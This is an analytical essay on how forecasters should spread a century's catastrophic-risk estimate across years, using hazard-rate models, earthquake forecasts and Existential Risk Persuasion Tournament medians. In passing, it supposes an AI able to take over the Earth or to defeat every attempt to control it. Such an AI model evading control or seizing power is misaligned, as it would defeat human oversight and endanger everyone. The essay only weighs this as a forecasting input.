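Nuclear war is an intermediate case. The weapons already exist, and a crisis could come in any year, but alliances, arsenals and leaders change. Shulman and Thornley quote an average of expert and superforecaster estimates that puts the risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. At a constant rate this is about 32% over a century, six times Ord's estimate of 5%. Part of the gap is probably because Ord's figure is for a full-scale war. But the experts and superforecasters may also have been thinking of the next few years, and not expected the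 same risk in 2100.

Rowe and Beard assume, unless a source says otherwise, that published estimates describe "business as usual", meaning that people stay as committed to preventing the catastrophe as they were when the estimate was made. This is a reasonable way to read a yearly estimate but a poor forecast for 74 years, because people may respond to a high estimate by taking precautions.

### Is an even spread the neutral choice?

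A forecaster may accept all this and still defend the even spread, without claiming that the risk is constant. She says that she has no idea when the catastrophe would come, so favouring some years over others would mean claiming knowledge she lacks. Her argument relies on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another.

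A forecaster could treat the years equally in more than one way. She could give each year an equal share of the total probability, or the same hazard rate, which is the chance of a catastrophe that year if none has happened yet. If the probability for 2100 is 10%, the two methods give nearly the same estimate for 2030, but if it is 90%, equal shares give 4.9% and equal hazard rates give 11.7%. Not knowing when a catastrophe would happen is no reason to prefer either method.

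It also isn't obvious that years are the right thing to treat equally. If the danger comes from what people build, it may make more sense to give equal risk to each unit of economic output. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, much more of the century's output comes in its later decades, and the 10% implies only about 0.2% by 2030 and 0.7% by 2040. The forecaster could defend these figures as neutral in the same way, though they are about a third of those she gets by treating years equally.

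Rowe and Beard make a related point about Bayesian probability, in which people update earlier beliefs on new evidence. Someone with no information has no earlier belief to update, so the starting probability has to come from elsewhere. The forecaster who gives 10% rarely starts with no information. She probably reached her figure by thinking about particular weapons, technologies or political conditions, which usually involves some thought about timing. If she thinks AI is the main danger, for example, she presumably has some view about how soon it could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

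An even spread is still useful as a first guess if the forecaster labels it as one. But it certainly doesn't represent ignorance of the rate.

### When the rate is uncertain

The calculation of 0.57% and 1.97% treated h as known. A forecaster may believe that the rate is constant but be unsure what it is. For example, Rowe and Beard quote a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% for the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. A constant rate at the bottom of this range gives a probability of less than 0.1% that such a war happens by 2100, and one at the top gives more than 99%.

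Here is a simple example. The forecaster thinks there is a 10.5% chance that the world faces a hazard rate of 4% a year, and otherwise no risk at all. Her probability for any date is 10.5% of what it would be at the 4% rate:

F(t) = 0.105 × (1 − exp(−0.04t))

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate known to be 0.142% a year | 0.57% | 1.97% | 10% |
| 10.5% chance of 4% a year, otherwise zero | 1.6% | 4.5% | 10% |

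Her estimate for 2100 is unchanged, but her estimate for 2030 has nearly tripled. If the dangerous rate is the true one, the catastrophe will probably come fairly early, and if it isn't, the later decades are safe.

Her averaged hazard rate also falls over time, even though she thinks the true rate is constant. Imagine 1,000 equally likely worlds at the start of 2027, of which 105 are dangerous and 895 are safe. The averaged rate is 4% × 105/1,000, or 0.42% a year. By the end of 2040, about 45 of the dangerous worlds have had their catastrophe. That leaves 60 dangerous worlds among the 955 without one, and the averaged rate has fallen to 0.25%. By the end of 2100 only about 5 dangerous worlds remain among 900, and the rate is about 0.02%. None of the worlds has become safer. The dangerous ones drop out faster, so the worlds that are left are increasingly the safe ones. (The same reasoning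 tells her how to revise her forecast as quiet years pass.)

The near figures can never move the other way. Write N for the 74 years to the end of 2100 and x for exp(−hN), the chance of getting through all of them at a given rate h. The chance of getting through the first t years at that rate is then x raised to the power t/N. Because t/N is less than 1, this function is concave, meaning that its curve bends downwards, and the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average:

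average of x^(t/N) ≤ (average of x)^(t/N)

The left side is the probability she assigns to avoiding a catastrophe for the first t years when she is unsure of the rate. The right side is what that probability would be under a single known rate that produces the same figure for 2100. Uncertainty about a constant rate can therefore raise her estimate of near-term risk but not lower it.

How much it raises the risk depends on how high the possible rates are. Suppose she thinks two rates are equally likely, one ten times the other, and keeps the total for 2100 at 10%. The rates are then about 0.027% and 0.27% a year, and her figures are 0.59% by 2030 and 2.03% by 2040, hardly different from before. Even at the higher rate, most worlds reach 2100 without a catastrophe, so few drop out. To get a large effect, she must give some weight to a rate so high that the catastrophe would probably happen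 well before the end of the century. Such a rate is more plausible for a new danger than for an old one. If the rate had been 4% a year since the end of 1945, for instance, the chance of reaching 2027 without the event would have been only about 4%.

Over much longer periods, even a low rate drops out of the average if a lower one is plausible. *Extinction risk and longtermism* compares the economist Nicholas Stern's extinction rate of 0.1% a year with Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds the two equally credible starts with an average rate of 0.055%. This average falls by less than 3% of its value in 74 years, but after 10,000 years it is almost exactly Ng's 0.01%. A comment under *The discount rate is not zero* cites a similar result by the economist Martin Weitzman, that the lowest plausible discount rate determines the average rate over long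 periods.

This also weakens an objection to high yearly estimates. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* calculates that at a risk of 0.2% a year, humanity would have a one in 500 million chance of lasting another 10,000 years, and calls this implausibly low for a species that has already lasted 200,000. The calculation applies to someone who is sure the rate is 0.2% and will stay there. A forecaster who gives even a 5% chance to a rate near zero would give humanity roughly a 5% chance of surviving that long, and can still think 0.2% is the most likely rate today.

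A forecaster who gives 10% by 2100 and believes the hazard rate is constant has to give at least 0.57% by 2030 and 1.97% by 2040, even if she is unsure what the rate is. She can give one in ten thousand for 2030 only if she believes the rate will rise.

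## Risks that rise, peak or fall

Earthquake forecasters often use a hazard rate that rises with time. Under Harry Reid's 1911 theory of elastic rebound, a fault releases its strain when it ruptures, so another large rupture soon afterwards is unlikely. The hazard rate then climbs as the strain returns. *Time-Dependent Earthquake Probability Maps*, from the US Geological Survey, describes forecasts based on the average time between a fault's earthquakes, how much that time varies, and when the last earthquake happened.

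### Strain on a fault

The Nankai Trough, an undersea trench off Japan's Pacific coast, last ruptured in 1944 and 1946. The Earthquake Research Committee's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）* (2025), a Japanese government assessment, estimates that large earthquakes there are about 117 years apart on average, and 79 years had passed by January 2025. In one of the committee's models, called Brownian passage time, strain builds up steadily, with random disturbances, until the fault gives way. The table compares this model's forecasts with those of a constant hazard rate that gives the same range of probabilities over fifty years.

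| Period from January 2025 | Committee's forecast | Constant rate with the same fifty-year range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.07–9% | 17–37% |
| 20 years | 6–30% | 31–60% |
| 30 years | 20–50% | 42–75% |
| 40 years | 40–70% | 52–84% |
| 50 years | 60–90% | 60–90% |

The committee thinks a large earthquake within fifty years is more likely than not, yet its range for the first ten years starts below one in a thousand. Spreading the fifty-year forecast at a constant rate would greatly overestimate the risk in the first decade.

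A rising hazard rate also changes the forecast from year to year. According to Kyodo News' *Chance of Japan's Nankai Trough megaquake raised to 80%* (2025), every January the committee recalculates the probability of a megaquake in the next 30 years to allow for the passage of time. The January 2025 figure was 75–82%, up from 74–81% (Fortune, 2025). If the hazard rate were constant, the figure would be the same every January.

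Those January figures came from a method that the committee has since revised. The new version still uses measurements of how far past earthquakes lifted the ground at one port, and it assumes that a smaller earthquake is followed by a shorter wait. The 1946 earthquake was smaller than the one before it, so this method gives an average gap of about 96 years and a 30-year probability of 60% to more than 90%. The model in the table gives 20–50% for the same fault and period. The committee publishes both because it cannot tell which is more reliable. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) article *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) warns readers not to merge them into a single range of 20% to 90%.

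In *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast*, Field, Biasi and colleagues (2015) compared 30-year probabilities based on the time since the last rupture with those from a constant rate. The Coachella section of the San Andreas fault last ruptured in about 1680, and its probability of a large earthquake was 27%, compared with 14% at a constant rate. The Kickapoo fault ruptured in 1992, and its probability was less than a quarter of the constant-rate figure. But Field and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has definitively confirmed elastic rebound for large earthquakes, and they gave a constant rate 20% of the weight in their forecast.

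These forecasters can estimate the average gap between large earthquakes from historical records, which go back to the year 684 for the Nankai Trough. There is no such record for human extinction, so a forecaster who expects the risk of a global catastrophe to rise needs another reason, often that some other event has to happen before the catastrophe can.

### Waiting for a technology

The risk from engineered viruses could jump suddenly. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) considers a future in which scientific advances abruptly raise the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe. It cites a book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to making biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, not access to materials. If new tools remove that obstacle in, say, 2038, the risk from engineered viruses could be tiny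 until then and much larger afterwards.

The simplest model of this kind has two stages. First the technology arrives. Then its arrival either causes a catastrophe at once or proves safe for good. (Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, discusses "transition risks", the dangers of passing through a change, alongside constant ones.) If A(t) is the probability that the technology has arrived by date t, and c is the probability that its arrival causes a catastrophe, then

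F(t) = c × A(t)

Suppose the forecaster who gives 10% for 2100 thinks the technology has a 90% chance of arriving by then. Her value for c is then 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. If she gives a 45% chance of arrival by 2040, her probability of a catastrophe by 2040 is 11% of 45%, or 5%. The table compares her with a forecaster who also gives 10% for 2100 but expects the technology to arrive later. Neither set of arrival figures comes from a survey.

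| | Arrival by 2030, 2040 and 2100 | Risk on arrival | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 10%, 45%, 90% | 11% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Late arrival | 1%, 10%, 70% | 14% | 0.14% | 1.4% | 10% |

These two forecasters agree about 2100 and nearly agree about how dangerous the technology is, but their figures for 2030 differ by a factor of about eight. One is above the 0.57% that a constant rate would give, and the other is well below it. Someone who knew only their 2100 figures could not tell the two forecasters apart.

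The risk on arrival cancels out if we compare two dates:

F(2040) = F(2100) × A(2040) / A(2100)

The share of the century's risk that occurs by 2040 therefore equals the share of the century's arrivals that occur by then. The forecaster can get from 10% to her near-term estimates without calculating c, but c is still worth checking, because if she thinks an 11% risk on arrival is far too high or too low, her 10% doesn't fit her other beliefs.

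She may also be unsure which arrival forecast to trust. If she gives the two equal weight and thinks arrival would be equally dangerous under both, she can average them. This gives arrival probabilities of 5.5% by 2030, 27.5% by 2040 and 80% by 2100, and catastrophe probabilities of 0.7% by 2030 and 3.4% by 2040.

The model so far has no delay between arrival and catastrophe, but a new technology may not be able to cause a catastrophe immediately. The atomic bombs of 1945, for example, were too few to end civilisation. Suppose that any catastrophe comes ten years after the technology arrives. A catastrophe by 2040 then requires arrival by 2030, and one by 2100 requires arrival by 2090. If the probability of arrival rises in a straight line between the dates in the table, the early-arrival forecaster gives an 82.5% probability of arrival by 2090. To keep her 10% for catastrophe by 2100, she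 must raise the risk on arrival to about 12%. Her figure for 2040 falls from 5% to 1.2%, which is 12% of her 10% probability of arrival by 2030, and her figure for 2030 falls to zero.

### The argument from an arrival forecast

The early-arrival forecaster's reasoning, without the delay, can be set out in full:

1. The catastrophe cannot happen before the technology arrives.
2. The probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 10%.
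3. The probability that the technology has arrived is 10% by 2030, 45% by 2040 and 90% by 2100.
4. The technology causes a catastrophe as soon as it arrives or not at all.
5. Its arrival is equally dangerous whenever it comes.

The five premises imply that the probability of a catastrophe is 1.1% by 2030 and 5% by 2040. A forecaster who accepts all five but gives 0.1% for 2040 contradicts herself. She can keep her 0.1% by rejecting a premise, but then she has to accept what follows from rejecting it.

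The first premise is doubtful if the 10% covers every kind of catastrophe. Suppose that 8 of the 10 percentage points depend on a new technology, and the other 2 come from existing dangers that stay constant. Those 2 points alone contribute about 0.11% by 2030, eleven times the one in ten thousand that some forecasters might give. To give a very low near-term figure, she would therefore have to believe both that existing dangers are very small and that new ones will take time to arrive.

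The arrival forecast in the third premise has to be for the technology that can cause the catastrophe. For example, an AI program that can do most office work might arrive long before one that could defeat every attempt to control it. Someone who used a forecast for the office-work program would place the risk too early, unless she allowed for the time between the two. Once she has chosen the right technology, she cannot give a catastrophe by 2030 a higher probability than the technology's arrival by 2030, even if she accepts only the first premise.

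The fourth premise makes the largest difference to the near-term figures. It can fail if there is a delay, or if the danger continues after the technology arrives, as in Clancy's scenario, where the yearly risk jumps and stays higher. The table gives both forecasters' figures under three views of what happens after arrival. All the figures assume a 10% probability for 2100 and linear interpolation between the arrival dates. In the last row, the yearly risk is zero before arrival and constant afterwards.

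| After the technology arrives | Early arrival: by 2030 | By 2040 | Late arrival: by 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe at once or never | 1.1% | 5.0% | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Catastrophe ten years later or never | 0% | 1.2% | 0% | 0.17% |
| Same risk every year from then on | 0.05% | 0.7% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

A continuing danger gives low probabilities for 2030 and 2040 because few possible futures include the technology for long before 2040. By 2100, many include decades of it. This explains how the late-arrival forecaster can estimate a risk of about one in ten thousand by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

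A forecaster who estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 also commits to a view about the years after 2100. To reach 10%, the early-arrival forecaster must assume a risk of about 0.25% a year once the technology exists, which would be 22% a century if it continued. The late-arrival forecaster must assume about 0.45% a year, or 36% a century. If they think these rates are too high to last, they must expect something to reduce the risk.

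Better defences could do so, which brings in the fifth premise. Clancy raises the possibility that advanced AI will produce technologies or strategies that eliminate the threat from biological weapons. If a forecaster expects defences to improve but keeps her 2100 figure the same, her figures for 2030 and 2040 must rise. Suppose the early-arrival forecaster thinks the technology would be half as dangerous if it came after 2040, because the world would be better prepared. To keep her total at 10%, she must put the risk at about 15% for an arrival by 2040 and 7.4% for a later one. This gives her 1.5% for 2030 and 6.7% for 2040, both higher than before. Improving defences are a reason to lower the 2100 figure, but a forecaster whose 10% already allows for them has to assign more of that risk to the early years.

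To move her risk the other way, she would have to believe that a later arrival is more dangerous. This could be true, since a later technology may be more powerful or may spread faster. But to give 0.5% for 2040 while keeping her arrival forecast, she would have to put the risk at about 1.1% for an arrival by 2040 and 21% for one afterwards, and she would need a good explanation for that nineteenfold increase.

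A forecaster who expects the technology soon can put nearly all of the risk after 2040 only if she also believes that catastrophe would come long after the technology arrives, that the danger accumulates over many years, or that the technology would be much more dangerous if it arrived late. Any of these could be true, but expecting an early arrival gives her no reason to believe them. A forecaster who expects a late arrival needs none of these assumptions, because her arrival forecast already puts most of the risk after 2040.

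### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations invent the means to destroy themselves. Some learn to limit the use of these means and survive this "time of perils", and the others perish. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) describes the modern version of this view, in which existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives.

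Toby Ord, who puts the risk for the century at one in six, is one of its best-known defenders. Following Sagan, he blames the danger more on too little wisdom than on too much technology. He thinks of humanity as a single agent still in its infancy, and hopes it will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and self-discipline as it matures. The risk would then fall even as technology advanced.

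Humanity's expected future is much longer if the risk eventually falls. In Thorstad's simplest model, a constant risk of 20% a century gives an expected future of only four more centuries. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, the expected future is about 641 centuries. Thorstad also calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in the first case and 16 centuries in the second, rising to 160 centuries if the later risk is 0.01%. (His text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but this is a slip, as his formula and table show.) Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) argues that high estimates of existential risk, which people often cite as a reason to work on reducing it, can greatly lower the value of that work.

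Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. By itself, this suggests that the risk will rise. Someone who expects it to fall must explain why, and Thorstad examines three proposed explanations.

Thorstad objects that Ord's appeal to wisdom gives too little detail about why humanity would grow wiser, or how this would make the world so much safer. He takes greater international unity as an example. A country with 5% of the world's people has a reason to protect its own citizens, while a united world would have a reason to protect everyone. That is twenty times as many people, so Thorstad thinks unity would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important. He considers this far too small an increase to produce the drop in risk that the view requires.

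The economist's version, due to Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that people spend more on safety as they grow richer. An extra pound spent on consumption then adds less to their welfare, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's model has one sector that produces consumption goods and another that produces safety. In it, the hazard rate at time t is

δₜ = δ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β)

where C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety, and δ, ε and β are constants. Risk rises with consumption and falls with safety. Under a range of assumptions, the best way to divide resources between them produces a hazard rate that rises at first, peaks and then falls towards zero. Clancy mentions some evidence that rich countries are already shifting towards safety. The share of research spending that goes to health has risen, for instance, and so has the cost of complying with major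 safety and environmental rules.

Thorstad says this is probably the best argument for a time of perils, but he has several objections. In the model, consumption drives the risk, but most people who think the risk is high worry about AI and engineered pathogens, which come from technology. Safety research can also create dangers. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it, and Ord himself thinks developing one would be a bad idea. Finally, the model's result depends on societies spending the right amount on safety. Each country gets only part of the benefit of making the world safer, so it has a reason to leave the spending to others.

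Space settlement is the remaining explanation, and Thorstad's reply to it is the most convincing of the three. Settlers on other planets could survive an asteroid impact on Earth, but Ord estimates the natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, a tiny part of his one-in-six estimate of total existential risk. An AI system able to take over the Earth could very likely reach a colony on Mars too. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but we are many millennia from building them.

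Thorstad's case has two gaps. First, he doesn't consider the suggestion that advanced AI could end the perilous period by managing the other risks, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. Second, a commenter on his forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objects to treating 0.01% a century as a low long-run risk. At that rate, the chance of surviving for ten billion years is practically zero, which the commenter finds absurd. This objection has some force, because if there is a reasonable chance that the long-run risk is far below 0.01%, that chance accounts for most of humanity's expected future.

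For the years to 2100, much less depends on this dispute. Thorstad argues against a drop of a hundredfold or more that then lasts for a very long time. A forecaster can accept his argument and still think the risk will peak in the 2050s and halve by the 2090s. Nor does belief in a time of perils tell her how to divide her 10% between the near and far parts of the century, because a perilous period of several centuries would cover all of it. She has to say when the risk will rise and when it will fall:

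| Hazard rate to 2100 | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant to 2100 | 0.57% | 1.97% | 10% |
| Constant to 2060, then zero | 1.2% | 4.2% | 10% |
| Zero to 2035, constant to 2060, then zero | 0% | 2.1% | 10% |

If the perilous period has already begun and ends in 2060, her estimates for 2030 and 2040 roughly double. If it begins in 2036, her estimate for 2040 is almost the same as under a constant rate, even though she expects a very different pattern of risk over the century. A single near-term estimate may therefore be weak evidence of how she expects risk to change over time. If she accepts Aschenbrenner's model and thinks the peak is still centuries away, the hazard rate will rise through 2100, so her estimates for 2030 and 2040 should be lower than those in the first row.

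### Extending a forecast beyond 2100

The shape of the curve matters even more when someone extends a forecast to later dates. The forecaster's 10% for 2100 is compatible with both a constant rate that continues after 2100 and a risk that ends that year. Her probability of a catastrophe within 1,000 years is about 76% in the first case and 10% in the second.

A 2026 modelling paper by Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez tries to measure this effect by estimating the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. It compares three kinds of model. The first has a time of perils. In the second, civilisation moves at random between several states, with competing routes to collapse. In the third, the hazard rate depends on how technological capability and governance develop. The paper gives each model a range of possible rates, then adjusts these ranges using forecasts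 of extinction by 2100 from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

The median probability of collapse ranges from about 0.01 to about 0.49, depending on the model. This range is wider than the uncertainty within any single model. Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes almost all of it to the choice of model structure, and concludes that any single figure for such a distant date mainly reflects the modeller's assumptions.

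The website Synapse Social lists the paper without naming a journal or mentioning peer review, so neither 0.01 nor 0.49 should carry much weight as an estimate of the risk. The conclusion about structure is more credible because it doesn't depend on either number being right. The natural rate of extinction is the only part of the models with solid data behind it, and for this the paper uses the upper limit from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). The tournament forecasts leave the paper's starting estimates almost unchanged, because they concern extinction rather than unrecoverable collapse and the paper allows for uncertainty about how the two are related.

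Working backwards from 2100 limits the absolute error more than working forwards does. Because of the ordering rule, a wrong assumption about how the risk changes over time can put the forecaster's figures for 2030 and 2040 off by at most ten percentage points, but it can put a figure for a date after 2100 off by as much as ninety. In relative terms, though, her figure for 2030 is hardly any safer. It ranges from zero to 1.5% across the models in this section, and that difference would matter to someone deciding how much to spend on precautions in the next four years.

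## What forecasters have reported for 2030, 2050 and 2100

Most surveys of catastrophic risk cover a single date, so they can't show how people divide a century's risk between its early and late years. The main exception is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which the same people estimated the probability of the same events by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100.

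### The tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, and the others were experts on particular risks. Of two posts written with the institute, Hadshar's gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and Williams's gives the reverse. Williams's figures must be right, because Hadshar's results include answers from 88 superforecasters.

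The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. According to Clancy, the forecasting had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and could revise them. Next, each team of superforecasters joined a team of experts to argue and revise again. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and reasoning and could revise once more. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce a consensus, but the two groups did not converge.

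The organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. Participants could not wait until 2100 to collect a prize, so for later dates the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, in which each participant also predicts what the others will forecast and earns more for predicting it well. Participants therefore answered the same question for 2030 and 2100 under different incentives.

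Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their figures reflect opinion at that time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have since resolved, but those were short-range questions on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy.

Here are some of the medians that Hadshar reports. The AI experts numbered 30 for catastrophe and 29 for extinction.

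| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
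| Natural extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Natural catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

"Natural" here evidently leaves out disease, since superforecasters gave natural pathogens alone a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100.

### The yearly rates

The periods between the dates have different lengths, so it is easier to compare them as yearly rates. For two dates a and b, the average hazard rate between them is

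ln[(1 − F(a)) / (1 − F(b))] / (b − a)

For nuclear catastrophe in 2031–2050, for example, the formula gives ln(0.995/0.9817)/20, or 0.067% a year. The next table applies the formula to each row, counting 8 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2030. It shows the rates as chances in a million per year because some are tiny.

| Event | Group | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
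| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.13 | 15 | 70 |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 25 | 540 | 390 |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 13 | 360 | 280 |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 440 | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 1.3 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 630 | 670 | 450 |
| Natural extinction | Superforecasters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Natural catastrophe | Superforecasters | 3 | 6 | 7 |
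| Catastrophe from any cause | Superforecasters | 1,100 | 1,500 | 1,100 |

Superforecasters' estimates imply a nearly flat annual risk of nuclear catastrophe, at about 0.06% until 2030, 0.07% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.04% from 2050 to 2100. Spreading their 4% estimate for 2100 evenly across the years gives 0.42% for 2030, close to the 0.50% they reported.

The same method fails badly for AI extinction. Superforecasters' rate rises more than a hundredfold after 2030 and nearly fivefold again after 2050, about 560-fold in all. Spreading their 0.38% for 2100 evenly would give 0.039% by 2030, about 390 times their stated median. That multiple is sensitive to the 2030 median, a very small, round number of one in a million. If the median had been one in 100,000, the multiple would be 39, which is still far from an even spread. The AI experts' rate is about 22 times higher in 2031–2050 than before,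 then falls by more than a quarter after 2050.

Natural hazards are a useful check because asteroids and volcanoes should be about as dangerous in 2090 as in 2025. The medians for natural extinction imply an almost constant rate, but those for natural catastrophe imply a rate that doubles, which is hard to explain except as noise or rounding. A twofold change in one of these rates is therefore weak evidence that forecasters expect the danger to change. The decline in nuclear risk after 2050 and the decline in the experts' AI rates are both less than twofold, while the increases in AI risk after 2030 are much larger.

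For risks from human activity, the rate also tends to rise more steeply for more severe events. The rate for nuclear catastrophe is flat, but the rate for nuclear extinction rises tenfold. Superforecasters' rate for AI catastrophe levels off after 2050, while their rate for AI extinction keeps climbing. A plausible reason is that existing weapons could kill a tenth of humanity, while killing nearly everyone may take something that nobody has built. The teams' arguments about AI fit this explanation. Hadshar reports that they mainly argued about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time and whether it would have a workable way to kill so many people. Sceptics pointed to the logistics and to the millions of people who live in remote places.

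Superforecasters put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9.05%, close to the 10% in the running example. Spreading that risk evenly over time would give 0.97% by 2030 and 3.3% by 2050, compared with their forecasts of 0.85% and 3.85%. An even spread approximates the total well because nuclear war contributes most of the early risk at a steady rate. But it is wrong by a factor of hundreds for AI, which contributes almost nothing before 2031.

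### Whose rates these are

These rates are calculated from medians, and the gap between two medians may not match the gap between any one forecaster's estimates, as the earlier example of three forecasters showed. The 560-fold rise could be typical of the 88 superforecasters, or it could appear in none of their individual forecasts.

The medians do show that the participants didn't all expect a constant hazard rate. If they had, their estimates would have ranked in the same order at every date, so the same people would have been in the middle each time and the medians would also have implied a constant rate. But a few people near the middle with steeply rising curves could be enough to produce the pattern. The published medians don't show how common such curves were. The institute could settle the question by calculating each participant's own hazard rates and publishing the median of those.

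The pattern also changes somewhat with the choice of participants. Hadshar gives separate medians for the top fifth of each group by reciprocal scoring. For AI extinction, the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth gave 0.0001% for 2030, 0.002% for 2050 and 0.088% for 2100. They placed only about 2% of the century's risk before 2051, compared with 8% for superforecasters as a whole. For AI catastrophe, the 5 top-scoring AI experts gave 0.03%, 0.5% and 3% for the same years, so their implied rate keeps rising after 2050 instead of falling. Five people are too few to overturn the result for all 30 experts, but their estimates are another reason not to put much weight on the experts' peak.

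One participant recalled in an online comment that some individual answers were incoherent. People had given an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, and someone asked to estimate how many humans would ever live in the future answered with a number below 100. The participant gave no count of such answers and didn't know whether the organisers had removed them. The published medians are all in the right order, but that can happen even when many individual answers are incoherent.

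### Pandemics

Clancy used the tournament to look for signs of the jump in biological risk described earlier. The relevant questions asked whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, a lower threshold than in the catastrophe questions. The table gives the medians and the yearly rates Clancy derived from them with the same kind of formula.

| Pathogen | Group | Medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Yearly rate to 2030, 2030–2050 and 2050–2100 |
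|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25%, 1.5%, 4% | 0.04%, 0.06%, 0.05% |
| Engineered | Biology experts | 1.22%, 8%, 10.25% | 0.18%, 0.35%, 0.05% |
| Natural | Superforecasters | 0.5%, 1.69%, 3.62% | 0.07%, 0.06%, 0.04% |
| Natural | Biology experts | 1%, 5%, 8.14% | 0.14%, 0.21%, 0.07% |

Both groups' rates for engineered pathogens rise after 2030, as Clancy's hypothesis predicts, but fall after 2050, although he assumes in his model that the higher risk persists. (He counts seven years from 2023 to 2030. The questions ran to the end of 2030, and counting eight would lower the experts' first rate to 0.15% and make the rise slightly steeper.) He calls the rise weak evidence because most of the changes are much smaller than the standard deviation of the forecasts. There were also only 14 biology experts. Williams reports that eight of them were graduate students, and that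 the group is unrepresentative of the field because it was recruited through organisations concerned with existential risk.

An appendix to Clancy's report puts the experts' rate for engineered pandemics after 2050 at 0.13% a year, while the table's 0.05% comes straight from their medians. For the higher figure, Clancy first estimates what the experts would have said if they had been sure that there would be no extinction from other causes and no transformation of the economy by AI. From other XPT answers, he estimates that experts gave about a 30% chance of one of these events by 2100, and he assumes that no engineered pandemic can follow either. This adjustment raises their 10.25% for 2100 to 14.62%, and most of the increase falls after 2050.

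The medians alone imply that the experts' rate falls sevenfold after 2050. With Clancy's adjustment, it falls about threefold, from 0.41% to 0.13%. If he is right, the later decades look safer partly because the experts believe AI will have changed or ended the world by then. His estimate is rough because the 30% is based partly on the views of AI experts, who were different people from the biology experts.

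Williams reports that teams discussing natural pandemics most often cited a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, and several noted that holding that rate constant would give a probability of about 20–24% by 2100. The medians of 3.62% and 8.14% are far below that, which Williams takes to mean that most participants thought the danger from natural pathogens had already declined. The near-term medians support her interpretation. If participants had expected medicine to reduce the historical rate gradually, their rate to 2030 should still have been close to 0.3% a year, but the superforecasters' rate was about a fifth of that.

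### Extinction after AGI

After the tournament, a follow-up survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly as this would. Hadshar compares the answers with what the same respondents, or nearly the same ones, had said about AI extinction in the tournament itself:

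| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of AI extinction risk if AGI arrives by 2070. But the question, as she quotes it, asked for the probability of human extinction without specifying AI as the cause, so a literal reading would include nuclear war and every other cause. The figures given AGI are also the same as those for extinction from all causes by 2100 in the main tournament, where the superforecasters' median was 1% and Clancy quotes 6% for the experts as a whole. So participants may have thought that AGI makes extinction much more likely, or some may have estimated the risk from all causes rather than from AI alone.

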